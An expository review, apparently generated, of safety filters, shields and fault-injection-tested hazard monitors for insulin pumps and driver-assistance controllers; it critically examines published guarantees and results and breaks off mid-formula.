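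The hard part is finding $h$. If the car's barrier function were the gap alone, it would leave out the braking distance, and no command could satisfy the condition at high speed and close range. Stolz and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the braking distance from the distance to each obstacle.

### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive safety filter needs only a small invariant set, because it searches for a plan that leads there. In each cycle it solves

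$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-\pi(x)\rVert$$

subject to three conditions: the states follow the model, none of them is a hazard, and the state after $N$ cycles lies in the small set. For the car, that final set could contain all states with a positive gap and no closing speed.

The filter executes $u_0$ and stores the rest of the plan. If the next search finds no solution, the filter carries out the stored plan, which still leads to the final set. If the model is exact, the machine therefore always has a safe plan to follow. Otherwise, each plan needs enough margin to absorb the model's error. The filter must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, which is easy in the five minutes that a pump has and harder in the fraction of a second available to a car.

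The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested also forecasts the effect of each command, but it has no final set. It can allow a dose because the forecast stays acceptable up to the horizon, even if glucose is by then falling too fast for the pump to prevent hypoglycaemia.

These methods draw on experts and data in different proportions:

| Method | What experts supply | What data can supply |
|---|---|---|
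| Simplex | The simple controller and a proof of which states it can handle | Physical limits, such as measured braking |
| Shield synthesis | The rules and any known physical restrictions | Thresholds in the rules |
| Projection | The hazard limits and a scale for comparing commands | The model that determines which commands are safe |
| Barrier function | The form of $h$ and the value of $\gamma$ | Quantities in $h$, such as the effect of a unit of insulin |
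| Predictive filter | The hazard limits and the final set | The forecasting model and a bound on its error |

### A margin for forecasting error

Any model fitted to data is wrong by some amount, and Kwon and colleagues proved how large a margin compensates for this. They consider a predictor that forecasts glucose over a fixed horizon for a proposed action $a$, and assume that

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{\tau}\big(\widehat{BG}_\tau(a)-BG_\tau(a)\big)\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge1-\alpha.$$

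Here $\widehat{BG}_\tau(a)$ is the forecast for time $\tau$ and $BG_\tau(a)$ is the true value. The assumption is that the predictor overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ anywhere in the horizon with probability at most $\alpha$. Underestimates do not matter here, because they only make the shield more cautious about low glucose.

If a shield permits an action only when the glucose forecast never falls below $70+\varepsilon$, the theorem guarantees that true glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL throughout the horizon with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\varepsilon=10$, a permitted action has a forecast of at least 80 throughout, so true glucose is at least 70 if the forecast is too high by at most 10. A similar argument with the signs reversed covers high glucose.

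Kwon and colleagues used the threshold of 80 with a predictor whose typical error over two hours was 4.42 mg/dL on simulated patients. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the overestimate at any single moment would exceed the 10 mg/dL margin about 1.2 percent of the time, and the largest overestimate in a two-hour forecast would exceed it more often. The networks that Prendin and colleagues trained on a real patient's records had typical errors of more than 21 mg/dL after only 30 minutes. On the same assumption, the networks' overestimates would exceed the margin about a third of the time. A margin that is adequate in simulation may therefore be far too small for a real patient.

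### What a one percent failure rate covers

The meaning of the theorem's per-action probability depends on which actions it averages over. Suppose engineers test the predictor on 1,000 proposed actions and find an excessive overestimate for ten of them, so $\alpha$ is 1 percent. If the shield permits only 100 of the 1,000, all ten errors could be among those 100, because an overestimate makes an action look safer than it is. The failure rate among permitted actions would then be 10 percent. In general, this rate can reach $\alpha$ divided by the share of actions that the shield permits.

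The problem disappears if the error bound holds separately in every situation that the shield can distinguish. Knowing the shield's decision then adds no information about the error, so the failure rate among permitted actions is also at most $\alpha$. But this assumption is much stronger, and an average over test data cannot establish it. The bound would have to hold both for a patient whose glucose is falling fast after exercise and for one who is asleep.

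The bound also applies to one decision at a time, and a pump makes 288 a day. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a day would be

$$1-0.99^{288}\approx 94\%.$$

The real figure should be much lower, since an overestimate of 10 mg/dL does no harm when the lowest forecast is 150. Successive forecasts also cover much of the same period, so their errors tend to occur together. But the theorem alone does not rule out a failure nearly every day.

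To guarantee at most a 1 percent chance of failure per day without assuming independence, $\alpha$ would have to be 1 in 28,800. Confirming such a rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 86,400 independent forecasts without failure. That is 300 days of five-minute cycles, and many more in practice because neighbouring forecasts are not independent.

The shield in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem because it only makes risky actions less likely. Suppose the network assigns 90 percent probability to a risky dose and 10 percent to a safe one. If the shield applies a penalty of 5 on the network's logarithmic scale, it divides the odds of the risky dose by 148, but that dose still has a probability of about 6 percent.

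Kwon and colleagues also turned the predictive check off while glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small amounts of noise there made the shield repeatedly recommend carbohydrate. The network acts alone in that range. Below 60, the fixed carbohydrate rule applies and also blocks all insulin. An action that meets the theorem's conditions can therefore take a patient to 75 mg/dL, where the shield does not check the next dose. The shield still improved time in range for most of the simulated controllers, but the theorem does not cover the shield as they ran it.

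### Estimating the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to find $\varepsilon$ for a chosen $\alpha$ without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. The engineer takes $n$ forecasts not used in training, records the largest overestimate in each and sorts these values from smallest to largest. The margin $\varepsilon$ is the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 forecasts and an $\alpha$ of 1 percent, this is the 990th smallest value.

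The method assumes that the new forecast is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, only ten of which lie above the chosen value. The method needs at least 99 forecasts at an $\alpha$ of 1 percent, and at least 28,799 at an $\alpha$ of 1 in 28,800.

Closed-loop control can violate conformal prediction's assumption that the data are exchangeable. Forecasts made five minutes apart share most of the same two-hour window, a new patient may respond differently from earlier ones, and the shield itself changes which doses the pump delivers. The guarantee is also an average over all forecasts, so forecasts for the actions the shield permits may still be wrong more often than average.

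An engineer could instead take one value from each patient, the largest overestimate for any candidate dose during a whole day. If new patients were exchangeable with the old ones, the margin would cover all of a day's decisions together, including those that the shield permits. But the margin would be much wider, and the engineer would need at least 99 patients for an $\alpha$ of 1 percent. The engineer would also need a simulator, because a real patient shows the effect of only one dose at a time.

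Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after a miss and narrows it after a run of good forecasts. This controls the share of misses over the long run, but people are still exposed to the misses that trigger a wider margin. Kwon and colleagues note that shields using this method reduced violations when the process stayed the same, but that the shields' formal guarantees often do not extend to distribution shift.

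### Safe sets estimated from data

Data can also help find the invariant set itself. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates sets of states from which some sequence of decisions keeps the process inside the set for $N$ cycles with a chosen probability. Experts supply the hazard limits, a small initial safe set and a list of features, which are functions of the state and command. The model expresses how likely each next state is by combining these features with weights estimated from the data.

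The program starts with the set of all states inside the hazard limits. For each state, it uses recorded transitions to estimate the probability that the best command keeps the system in the set, then subtracts a penalty that is larger where there are few records. It removes every state whose result is too low and repeats until the set stops changing.

Reusing the same data causes a selection problem here too. The penalty gives a valid bound for a set of states chosen in advance, but the program uses the data to choose its set and can keep states that look safe by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require a second, independent batch of recordings to certify the result.

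They tested the method on a version of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The state consists of the car's position and speed, and the car has three commands. They trained each of two learning algorithms 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it. Without the shield, 9 of each algorithm's 30 runs stayed within the limits throughout. With it, all 30 did. The shield also increased the number of runs in which one algorithm reached the goal from 23 to 28. The other algorithm's number fell from 23 to 20, probably because the shield stopped the car from building up enough speed.

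Thirty runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent. Hashimoto and colleagues also set the uncertainty penalty with a tuning parameter instead of the value the theorem requires, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these runs.

The other obstacle is the size of the grid. The program used a grid of 200 positions by 30 speeds, or 6,000 points. The expert insulin rules use four quantities, so a grid with 100 values for each would have 100 million points. The controllers that Kwon and colleagues tested receive 14 quantities.

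### Constraints inside the network

Chung and Kousik built the shield into the controller by making projection the last layer of the neural network. Every output is then safe by construction, both during and after training, and training can adjust the network to perform well with the projection in place.

Their design also handles safe sets made of separate pieces, as when a car can pass an obstacle on either side but cannot drive through it. A second network predicts which piece is nearest, and the last layer projects onto that piece. If the prediction is wrong, the command may be worse but is still safe, because the layer only projects onto pieces that contain safe commands.

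Chung and Kousik tested it on a double integrator, a point that moves along a line under a commanded acceleration, so the state again has two quantities. They also learned the invariant set with a neural network and then checked it mathematically. From 3,000 starting points, every ten-step run on a verified set stayed safe. On a set that they had learned but not verified, 20 of the 3,000 runs broke a safety limit, and in another five the controller reached a state for which the set had no safe command. They conclude that such a network needs a backup controller, which is the central component of Simplex.

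Even for this small problem, the safe commands were split into 5,325 to 13,251 pieces. Verification also becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows.

Kresse and colleagues instead repair a finished controller until they can prove it is safe. Their controller divides the possible states into cells and gives one command for each. A program follows every state the car could reach from the starting region. When it finds a possible collision, it searches backwards for an earlier command to change. If the search succeeds, the rest of the controller stays the same.

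They applied this to adaptive cruise control behind a lead vehicle at constant speed, with two state variables, the gap and the relative speed. The program repaired all five learned controllers and proved each one safe for unlimited time, from starting states that covered about 96 percent of the relevant safe region. Expert knowledge greatly shortened the search. On a smaller version of the task, the search took an average of 163 seconds when it started with only the definition of a collision and did not record losing states as it found them, and 3 seconds when the researchers supplied the braking-distance formula.

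Another of their tests shows how proof differs from simulation. A controller for a simulated car caused no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but the program could not certify the controller until it had changed the command in 39 cells. The runs almost never visited some of those cells. These cells may contain rare failures the runs missed, or the program's approximation may have included states the car could never reach.

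### When the machine changes

A proof also becomes out of date when someone modifies the machine or its parts wear. Stolz and colleagues simulated a vehicle with four state variables (two position coordinates, speed and heading) among ten circular obstacles. They trained five controllers with a shield whose barrier function used the vehicle's mass and maximum braking force, then changed the vehicle.

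When the shield kept the old values, collisions occurred mainly with weaker brakes or a heavier vehicle, because both increase the braking distance. This distance is $mv^2/(2F_b)$, where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed and $F_b$ the braking force. If the force falls from 2 to 0.5, the lowest value tested, the vehicle needs four times the distance that the old shield allows for.

Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions in every configuration tested, without retraining the controller. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often because it had to allow for the longer braking distance. But the updating program could read the new mass and braking force directly from the simulator. In a real car, someone would first have to notice that the brakes had worn and measure by how much.

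## Fault-injection experiments on hazard alarms

Every guarantee in the previous section depends on a model of the controlled system, and nobody has an exact model of a patient. Engineers can instead use fault injection to produce thousands of dangerous runs in a simulator and count how often a shield detects the danger in time. The experiments in this section mainly test a shield's alarms.

### The insulin testbed

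For their 2021 monitor, Zhou and colleagues connected each of two insulin controllers to a different patient simulator. OpenAPS ran with Glucosym, which models ten real adults with type 1 diabetes. Basal-Bolus, a simpler controller, ran with ten of the 30 virtual patients in the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for testing before human trials. Because the pairings never changed, a difference between the two sets of results could come from the controller or the simulator.

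Each run lasted 150 control cycles, or 12.5 hours. Glucose started at one of seven values between 80 and 200 mg/dL, and the patient neither ate nor exercised, as if asleep after dinner. During the run, a program corrupted one value inside the controller for a limited time. It could set the value to zero, freeze it, push it to its maximum or minimum, or add or subtract an error. For example, the controller might dose for the highest possible glucose value while the patient's true glucose was 110 mg/dL. The monitor still received the correct readings.

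Each patient went through 882 such runs, which makes 17,640 runs and about 2.6 million cycles in total. To decide afterwards which runs had become hazardous, the researchers used an established risk score for a glucose reading $G$:

$$\text{risk}(G)=10\,\big(1.509\,[(\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381]\big)^2$$

The score is zero near 112.5 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. A stretch of readings, such as an hour, counted as hazardous if its average risk exceeded 5 on the low side or 9 on the high side and was still rising. Those limits correspond to readings of about 77 and 187 mg/dL, so the labels don't exactly match the usual range of 70 to 180.

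Without a monitor, 33.9 percent of the injected faults led to a hazard with OpenAPS and 39.3 percent with Basal-Bolus. The OpenAPS rate ranged from 6.7 to 92.4 percent across patients. Faults that pushed the insulin rate or the glucose value to its maximum were among the most dangerous, because the extra insulin kept working after the fault had ended. Hazards occurred an average of about three hours after the fault. But in 7.1 percent of the hazardous OpenAPS runs, the hazard came before the fault, so the fault can't have caused it.

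### Fitting thresholds to runs that ended badly

The monitor checks the twelve expert rules described earlier. One of them forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board exceeds a threshold $\beta$. A program fits $\beta$ using runs that ended in a hazard, based on how much insulin was on board when the controller gave the unsafe command.

Let $r$ be the margin by which a hazardous run satisfies the rule's condition, here insulin on board minus $\beta$. If $r$ is negative, the condition fails and the monitor stays silent before a hazard. If $r$ is large, the threshold is looser than it needs to be, and the monitor will also raise alarms in harmless situations. The program chooses $\beta$ to minimise the average over the hazardous runs of

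$$L(r)=e^{-r}+r-\frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}.$$

This loss is about 1.60 at $r=-1$ and 0.50 at $r=0$, reaches its minimum of 0.38 near $r=0.5$, and climbs to 2.05 at $r=3$. Missing the condition by 3 gives a loss of about 17.1, eight times the loss from satisfying it by 3, because the first term grows exponentially for negative $r$ while the loss grows only linearly for large positive $r$. The exponential growth discourages thresholds that miss hazardous runs, while the linear growth pulls the threshold up close to the data.

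Suppose that three hazardous runs had 2, 3 and 5 units on board. Minimising the squared margin would put the threshold at their mean, 3.33, and the monitor would miss two of the three. The new loss puts it at about 2.44, which misses one. The optimisation problem also requires $r$ to be non-negative for every hazardous run, which limits the threshold to at most 2. The solution is then exactly 2, and all three runs trigger an alarm. A threshold of zero would also catch all three, but it would forbid far more harmless commands.

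The loss uses only hazardous runs, so it doesn't measure false alarms and limits them only by keeping the threshold tight. It also depends on units, because a margin of 0.5 means half a unit of insulin in one rule and half a milligram per decilitre of glucose in another, unless the programmer rescales the quantities first.

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their paper prints the formula with $r$ in place of the 1 in the last denominator, which looks like a misprint. The change moves the minimum to about $r=0.27$, but the curve is still steep on the left and gentle on the right.

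### How accurate the alarms were

An alarm that comes before a hazard should count as correct, even though the patient is still safe at that moment. The researchers therefore counted an alarm as correct if a hazard followed within a set time window, and as false otherwise. They summarised the results with the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct alarms, $FP$ of false alarms and $FN$ of misses. A perfect monitor scores 1. Correct silences don't enter the formula, which is useful here because most cycles are safe and a monitor that never raised an alarm would still be right most of the time.

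The experiments compared the fitted rules with several alternatives. A guideline monitor raised an alarm when glucose left the range of 70 to 180, changed too quickly, or stayed unusually high or low for that patient for about 25 minutes. A model-based monitor used an equation to predict glucose one cycle ahead. Another monitor used the same expert rules without fitted thresholds. The other three were trained on the labelled runs: a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, a feed-forward neural network, and a recurrent network (LSTM), which processes the last 30 minutes of data in order. The table gives the 2021 results per cycle.

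| Monitor | False alarms, OpenAPS | Missed, OpenAPS | F1, OpenAPS | False alarms, Basal-Bolus | Missed, Basal-Bolus | F1, Basal-Bolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 2% | 32% | 0.73 | 99% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Model-based | 2% | 33% | 0.73 | 1% | under 1% | 0.96 |
| Untuned rules | 1% | 21% | 0.84 | 5% | under 1% | 0.87 |
| Fitted rules | about 1% | under 1% | 0.97 | under 1% | 2% | 0.98 |
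| Decision tree | 8% | under 1% | 0.81 | 20% | under 1% | 0.62 |
| Feed-forward network | 5% | 3% | 0.86 | 1% | 45% | 0.67 |
| Recurrent network | 4% | 1% | 0.88 | 1% | 3% | 0.94 |

The fitted rules had the highest F1 scores with both controllers, but the size of their lead depends on the comparison. Their largest gain in the 2021 paper, an F1 score 1.4 times higher, was over a guideline monitor that raised an alarm in nearly every safe cycle with Basal-Bolus. In the 2023 experiments, that monitor had a false-alarm rate of 7 percent and an F1 score of 0.75, so the fitted rules' lead over it was smaller. The rules' own scores hardly changed, at 0.96 with OpenAPS and 0.97 with Basal-Bolus, which confirmed their accuracy.

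Rates per cycle also understate how often a patient would experience false alarms. When the researchers counted longer stretches of each run instead, the fitted rules' false-alarm rate in 2021 was 12 percent with OpenAPS and 10 percent with Basal-Bolus. That could mean a needless alarm on about one uneventful night in nine. The decision tree raised false alarms in 56 percent of the hazard-free OpenAPS runs and in almost all of the hazard-free Basal-Bolus runs.

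Much of the accuracy comes from how the thresholds are fitted. Zhou and colleagues compared their loss function with that of an earlier fitting program, TeLEx, on 50 runs of one simulated patient. The F1 score was 0.94 with their thresholds and 0.60 with TeLEx's.

The choice of data also matters. The 2023 monitor missed 2 percent of hazards with thresholds fitted to faulty runs and 27 percent with thresholds fitted to fault-free runs. These results are less encouraging for real use, because nobody can inject faults into a real patient's pump to collect the better data. A patient's own thresholds would have to come from a simulation of that patient or from uneventful records.

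Thresholds can also come from other patients. In 2021, the researchers fitted thresholds to 70 percent of the patients and tested them on the rest. For the three patients whose results they listed, the monitor missed 21 to 28 percent of hazards, compared with at most 2 percent using each patient's own thresholds. In 2023, the monitor missed 8 percent of hazards using other patients' thresholds, and its false-alarm rate was also 8 percent. These results are a better guide than the main table to how the monitor would perform on a new patient's first day.

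### Warning time and recovery

The 2021 monitor raised its alarm about two hours before the hazard on average. The 2023 paper reported this lead time as about 100 minutes, still longer than the 60 to 90 minutes insulin takes to reach its peak effect. The guideline and model-based monitors raised their alarms at least 1.6 hours later than the fitted rules. The learned monitors raised theirs about 40 minutes earlier on average, but their timing varied more from run to run.

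To test whether the warnings were useful, Zhou and colleagues connected four of the monitors to the pump and reran the simulations. All four used the same correction, which isolated the effect of the alarms. The pump stopped if the alarm indicated too much insulin and delivered a fixed maximum dose if the alarm indicated too little.

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused by false alarms |
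|---|---|---|
| Fitted rules | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Feed-forward network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Model-based | 4.3% | 123 |

A monitor can have a high F1 score and still warn too late to prevent harm. The model-based monitor scored 0.96 with Basal-Bolus, but it predicted hazards one cycle ahead, which gives the pump five minutes to counteract insulin that acts for hours. The decision tree warned earliest but issued many false alarms, and a false alarm about too little insulin caused the pump to give a maximum dose to someone who didn't need it.

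The fitted rules missed at most 2 percent of hazards in the alarm tests but failed to prevent 46 percent of hazards. The alarms can therefore explain only a small part of these failures. The rest come from the correction, which was a fixed dose, and from the pump's inability to remove insulin it has already delivered. *KnowSafe* later replaced the fixed dose with planned doses.

### Putting the rules into a network's training

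A network can find patterns that no expert wrote down, so the 2023 paper also tried to combine the two kinds of monitor. The network outputs a probability $y$ that the recent commands are unsafe. During training, the program minimises

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{data}}+w\,\lvert y-I\rvert,$$

where the first term penalises disagreement with the recorded outcome. The indicator $I$ is 1 if any expert rule classifies the situation as unsafe and 0 if none does, and $w$ sets how much the rules count. The rules here have unfitted thresholds.

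Suppose a rule flags a case in which no hazard followed. The usual data term is then $-\ln(1-y)$, which is lowest at $y=0$, while the rule term is lowest at $y=1$. With $w=1$, the best output for this single case is still 0, which matches the recorded outcome. With $w=2$, it is 0.5, so training pushes the network toward an undecided output. The researchers chose $w$ so that the two terms were of similar size, which gives the rules real influence even when they are wrong. Nothing enforces the rules after training, so the finished network can still break them.

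Zhou and colleagues tested these hybrid monitors on the insulin testbed and on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people use in their own cars. The table gives F1 scores per cycle.

| Monitor | OpenAPS | Basal-Bolus | OpenPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned rules | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Fitted rules | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Feed-forward network with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
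| Recurrent network | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The rules clearly helped the feed-forward network with Basal-Bolus, cutting its missed hazards from 56 to 27 percent. The recurrent network gained much less. With OpenAPS, the rules eliminated nearly all its false alarms but raised its missed hazards from 6 to 23 percent. With Basal-Bolus, its missed hazards rose from 6 to 17 percent. The rule-trained recurrent network had the best insulin scores, 0.87 and 0.92, when results were counted over longer stretches of each run. But accepting more missed hazards for fewer false alarms seems a poor trade for a shield, since an undetected overdose is usually worse than a needless alarm.

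Even the apparent gain with OpenAPS is uncertain. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) reports 0.93 for the plain recurrent network on this task, but the 2023 paper reports 0.81. Both report 0.86 for the version trained with rules, so the rules either raised the score by 0.05 or lowered it by 0.07, depending on which baseline is right.

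### The driving test

OpenPilot followed a car in four simulated situations that US regulators consider high-risk. The lead car held a steady 40 miles per hour, sped up and then slowed, slowed and then sped up, or braked to a stop. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the researchers injected 1,200 faults into each situation. They counted a run as hazardous if the cars collided, or if OpenPilot stopped with the lead car more than 100 metres away, where a car behind might hit it. Of all runs, 39.9 percent were hazardous.

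Six expert rules used the headway time (the gap divided by the follower's own speed), the closing speed, and the trend in closing speed. One rule required the car to brake when the headway time was below a threshold and the closing speed was increasing. The fitted thresholds were between two and three seconds.

Fitting the rules mattered more here than it did for insulin. The untuned rules wrongly flagged 29 percent of safe cycles, and fitting cut that to under 1 percent. The same untuned rules were used in the networks' training loss, which explains why both networks did worse with them, and Zhou and colleagues gave a similar explanation. A rule that is wrong that often trains the network to raise false alarms or make less confident predictions.

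The 2023 paper's largest claimed improvement, an F1 score 4.7 times higher, comes from comparing the fitted rules in this driving test with a model-based monitor that missed 90 percent of hazards. That monitor warns when the car would have to brake at 3 m/s² for at least a second. The plain recurrent network scored 0.99, slightly above the fitted rules' 0.97. The driving results therefore don't support a general claim that expert rules beat learned monitors, although the fitted rules nearly matched the network with a much simpler, readable program.

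In these runs, hazards occurred an average of 6.4 seconds after a fault, and the fitted rules raised an alarm two to three seconds before the hazard. Whether that leaves enough time depends on who reacts. If the alarm comes 2.5 seconds before a collision at constant closing speed and the car can brake at 5 m/s², automatic braking without delay can prevent the collision at closing speeds up to 25 m/s. The 2023 paper assumed that the monitor would alert the driver or patient, who would then take over. A driver who needs 1.92 seconds to respond, the human value in Elli's calibration, has 0.58 seconds left to brake and can prevent the collision only at closing speeds up to 5.8 m/s.

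The researchers also trained a network to estimate the time between an alarm and the hazard. Its average error was 0.12 seconds for driving but 45 minutes for insulin, close to half the average warning time for insulin. Discarding alarms whose estimated hazard was unusually far off still cut the fitted rules' false-alarm rate by 44 to 62 percent, depending on the simulator.

### Noise and small deliberate changes

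All these results assume that the monitor receives correct inputs. The 2022 study relaxed that assumption for the insulin networks in two ways. First, the researchers added random noise to the sensor data, with a spread of between a tenth of the data's own standard deviation and the whole of it. Second, they made small changes designed to mislead the network, using the fast gradient sign method:

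$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input and $J$ is the network's error. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which changing each input raises the error fastest, and the method moves every input by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. In one example, this changed the network's output from unsafe, with 93.39 percent confidence, to safe, with 99.98 percent confidence.

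Random noise lowered the recurrent network's F1 score with OpenAPS by 36.8 percent and the feed-forward network's by 9.1 percent. Zhou and colleagues attributed the difference to the recurrent network's memory, which carries errors from earlier readings into later decisions. Training both networks with the expert rules reduced the share of predictions that flipped by up to 22.2 percent on average under noise and up to 54.2 percent under deliberate changes.

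A monitor can give the same verdict with and without noise and still be wrong. One that always output "safe" would never change its verdict, and the rule-trained recurrent network missed more hazards than the plain one even in clean conditions. F1 scores are better evidence, and they also stayed higher for the rule-trained networks when the inputs were noisy. But F1 can mislead too. With Basal-Bolus, the plain feed-forward network's score rose as the researchers added noise, because the noise set off extra alarms in a monitor that had been missing about half the hazards.

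An attacker needs full access to the network to compute the deliberate changes exactly. The researchers also tested an attacker who could only query the monitor, and who trained a substitute network on its answers and computed the changes from that. These attacks worked less well, flipping at most 23 percent of the plain recurrent network's verdicts, and training with the rules cut that share by more than 90 percent.

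Both kinds of change were deliberately small. Noise that averages out to zero does not represent a sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high for an hour, and such an error would distort the output of the fitted rules as well as the networks.

### Training and testing on the same kind of fault

A more basic weakness of the accuracy figures is that one program generated the faults for both fitting and testing. The researchers divided the runs into four parts, fitted on some and tested on the rest, so no monitor was tested on a run used to fit it. But a test run could easily be nearly the same as a fitting run, with the same patient and the same corrupted value but a different starting time. A score of 0.97 therefore mostly shows that a monitor recognises new examples of the kinds of fault it was fitted on.

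In one of the 2021 tests, the researchers ran the monitors on fault-free simulations. The learned monitors' F1 scores fell by at least 48.9 percent, while those of the fitted rules fell by 3.9 percent. This is the best argument in these papers for using expert rules. The fault data only adjust the rules' thresholds, so the rules are less likely to overfit to one fault generator. Recordings from a clinical trial offer weaker support. The fitted rules scored 0.86 on them, but had been fitted to part of the same recordings.

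In 2023, Zhou and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew all the rules and thresholds and interfered only while no rule's context applied. None of these attacks caused a hazard with the fitted thresholds. This is surprising for insulin, because the rules don't forbid extra doses when glucose is above target and plenty of insulin is already active in the body. The simulation may have rarely reached that situation, because the patients never took the large meal doses that usually lead to insulin stacking, and the attacker had to stay within the controller's accepted range of values. The result supports the rules for a night without meals, but a test with meals could turn out differently.

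A learned controller's mistakes may also differ from all of these faults. The injected errors occurred once per run and lasted for a limited time, and many pushed a value to an extreme. A neural network might instead give slightly too much insulin in every cycle after exercise, even with correct readings. The rules do not depend on the size of a dose, so a slightly high steady rate could go undetected for a long time.

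Zhou's dissertation describes a way to generate harder faults. The method uses the expert analysis to choose when a fault would do the most damage, then searches for values that cause a hazard quickly without triggering existing safety mechanisms. This should find dangerous cases that random timing misses. But if the same analysis is used to choose the faults and define the alarms, both will omit any context the experts overlooked, and the monitor will look complete. The test would be more independent if the monitor were fitted to some types of fault and tested on others, or if a second team wrote the faults without seeing the rules.

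## Fault-injection experiments on corrective action

The fixed corrections in the 2021 experiments prevented only 54 percent of hazards. *KnowSafe* instead forecasts glucose, plans a path back to the target range and calculates the doses that should produce that path. Zhou and colleagues tested it on the same insulin testbed, with the same two conventional controllers and the same kinds of injected fault.

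### Forecasts that respect the body's limits

Two neural networks forecast glucose and insulin on board from recent states and commands. The short-range network forecasts six control cycles (30 minutes) ahead, and the long-range network forecasts 24 cycles (two hours) ahead. The long-range network runs only if the short-range forecast shows no hazard.

A network trained only to match recordings can forecast changes that no body could produce. The training program therefore adds a penalty for such forecasts and minimises

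$$\text{loss}=\eta\,E(\hat X,X)+(1-\eta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,E\big(\mu(\hat x_{t+i+1}),\,\bar s_{t+i}\big).$$

Here $X$ is the recorded sequence of states, $\hat X$ is the forecast, and $E$ measures the gap between its two arguments, for example as a squared error. The function $\mu$ converts a state into the quantities that the experts' limits apply to, such as rates of change. The value $\bar s$ is the one closest to the forecast among those the process could reach in one cycle within those limits. The switch $c_i$ is 0 if the corresponding step of the forecast is within the limits and 1 if it is not. The researchers tuned the balance $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, by hand.

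Suppose glucose is 140 mg/dL and can change by at most 5 mg/dL per cycle, but the network forecasts 131 for the next cycle. The closest reachable value is 135, so this step adds a squared error of 16 to the penalty, and training pulls the forecast toward 135.

The penalty pulls the forecast toward 135 just as strongly if the patient's glucose really did drop to 132. With $\eta=0.8$, the forecast with the lowest loss is $0.8\times132+0.2\times135=132.6$. The penalty therefore makes the forecast slightly too high during an unusually fast fall, which is dangerous when the shield is meant to detect low glucose. To avoid this, the limits have to be wide enough to include real emergencies.

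If any forecast state is hazardous, the shield computes the mitigation deadline,

$$\mathcal D=\min\{t':\hat x_{t'}\in\mathcal X_h\}-t,$$

where $t$ is the present cycle and $\mathcal X_h$ is the hazardous region. If the first hazardous forecast is nine cycles away, the shield has 45 minutes.

The next table compares the networks to versions trained without the penalty. Each pair of numbers gives the result without the penalty first.

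| Simulator and range | Typical glucose error (mg/dL) | Hazardous runs missed | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym, 30 minutes | 0.61 → 0.38 | 0.8% → 0% | 1.7% → 0.3% |
| Glucosym, two hours | 2.34 → 1.46 | 3.7% → 1.4% | 9.1% → 6.1% |
| UVA-Padova, 30 minutes | 3.14 → 2.85 | 4.5% → 0% | 8.2% → 1.2% |
| UVA-Padova, two hours | 7.66 → 7.20 | 21.3% → 1.5% | 9.1% → 3.9% |

The penalty improved every figure. The largest improvement, a drop in the miss rate from 21.3 to 1.5 percent, may be partly a misprint. The F1 score of 0.899 reported for the network with the 21.3 percent rate would correspond to a miss rate of about 6 percent at the testbed's overall hazard rate. Averaging over patients could also explain some of the difference. Errors were larger with UVA-Padova, and Zhou and colleagues suggested that its simulated sensor noise was the reason.

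In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Zhou and colleagues claimed "no false negatives", meaning no missed hazards, but this is true only of the 30-minute network. The two-hour network missed about 95 of the 6,545 hazardous runs, and in those the patient had at most half an hour of warning. The researchers also counted whole runs, so a hazard counted as detected even if the alarm came one cycle before it.

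As in the alarm experiments, the test runs closely resembled the training runs. The program trained separate networks for each patient on three quarters of that patient's 882 runs and tested them on the rest. Each run closely matches eight others that have the same starting glucose and corrupted value but a different start time or duration. If the program split the runs at random, the chance that none of those eight was in the training set is about 1 in 65,000.

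### Planning a path back

Once the shield predicts a hazard, it must find a sequence of doses that avoids the hazard. Trying every sequence would take too long, since even four possible doses per cycle give about 280 trillion two-hour sequences. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a planner to choose the states that the patient should pass through, and then a network to find doses to match.

The planner looks for the quickest return to the target range of 120 to 150 mg/dL:

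$$\min\ (\text{time to recovery})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\Delta x_i}{T}\in A_i,\;\; \frac{\Delta(\Delta x_i)}{T^2}\in B_i,\;\; x\notin\mathcal X_h,\;\; \text{path length}<\mathcal D.$$

Here $x_i$ is either glucose or insulin on board, $T$ is the length of a cycle and $\Delta$ is the change from one cycle to the next. The ranges $A_i$ limit how fast each quantity may change, and the ranges $B_i$ limit how abruptly that rate may change:

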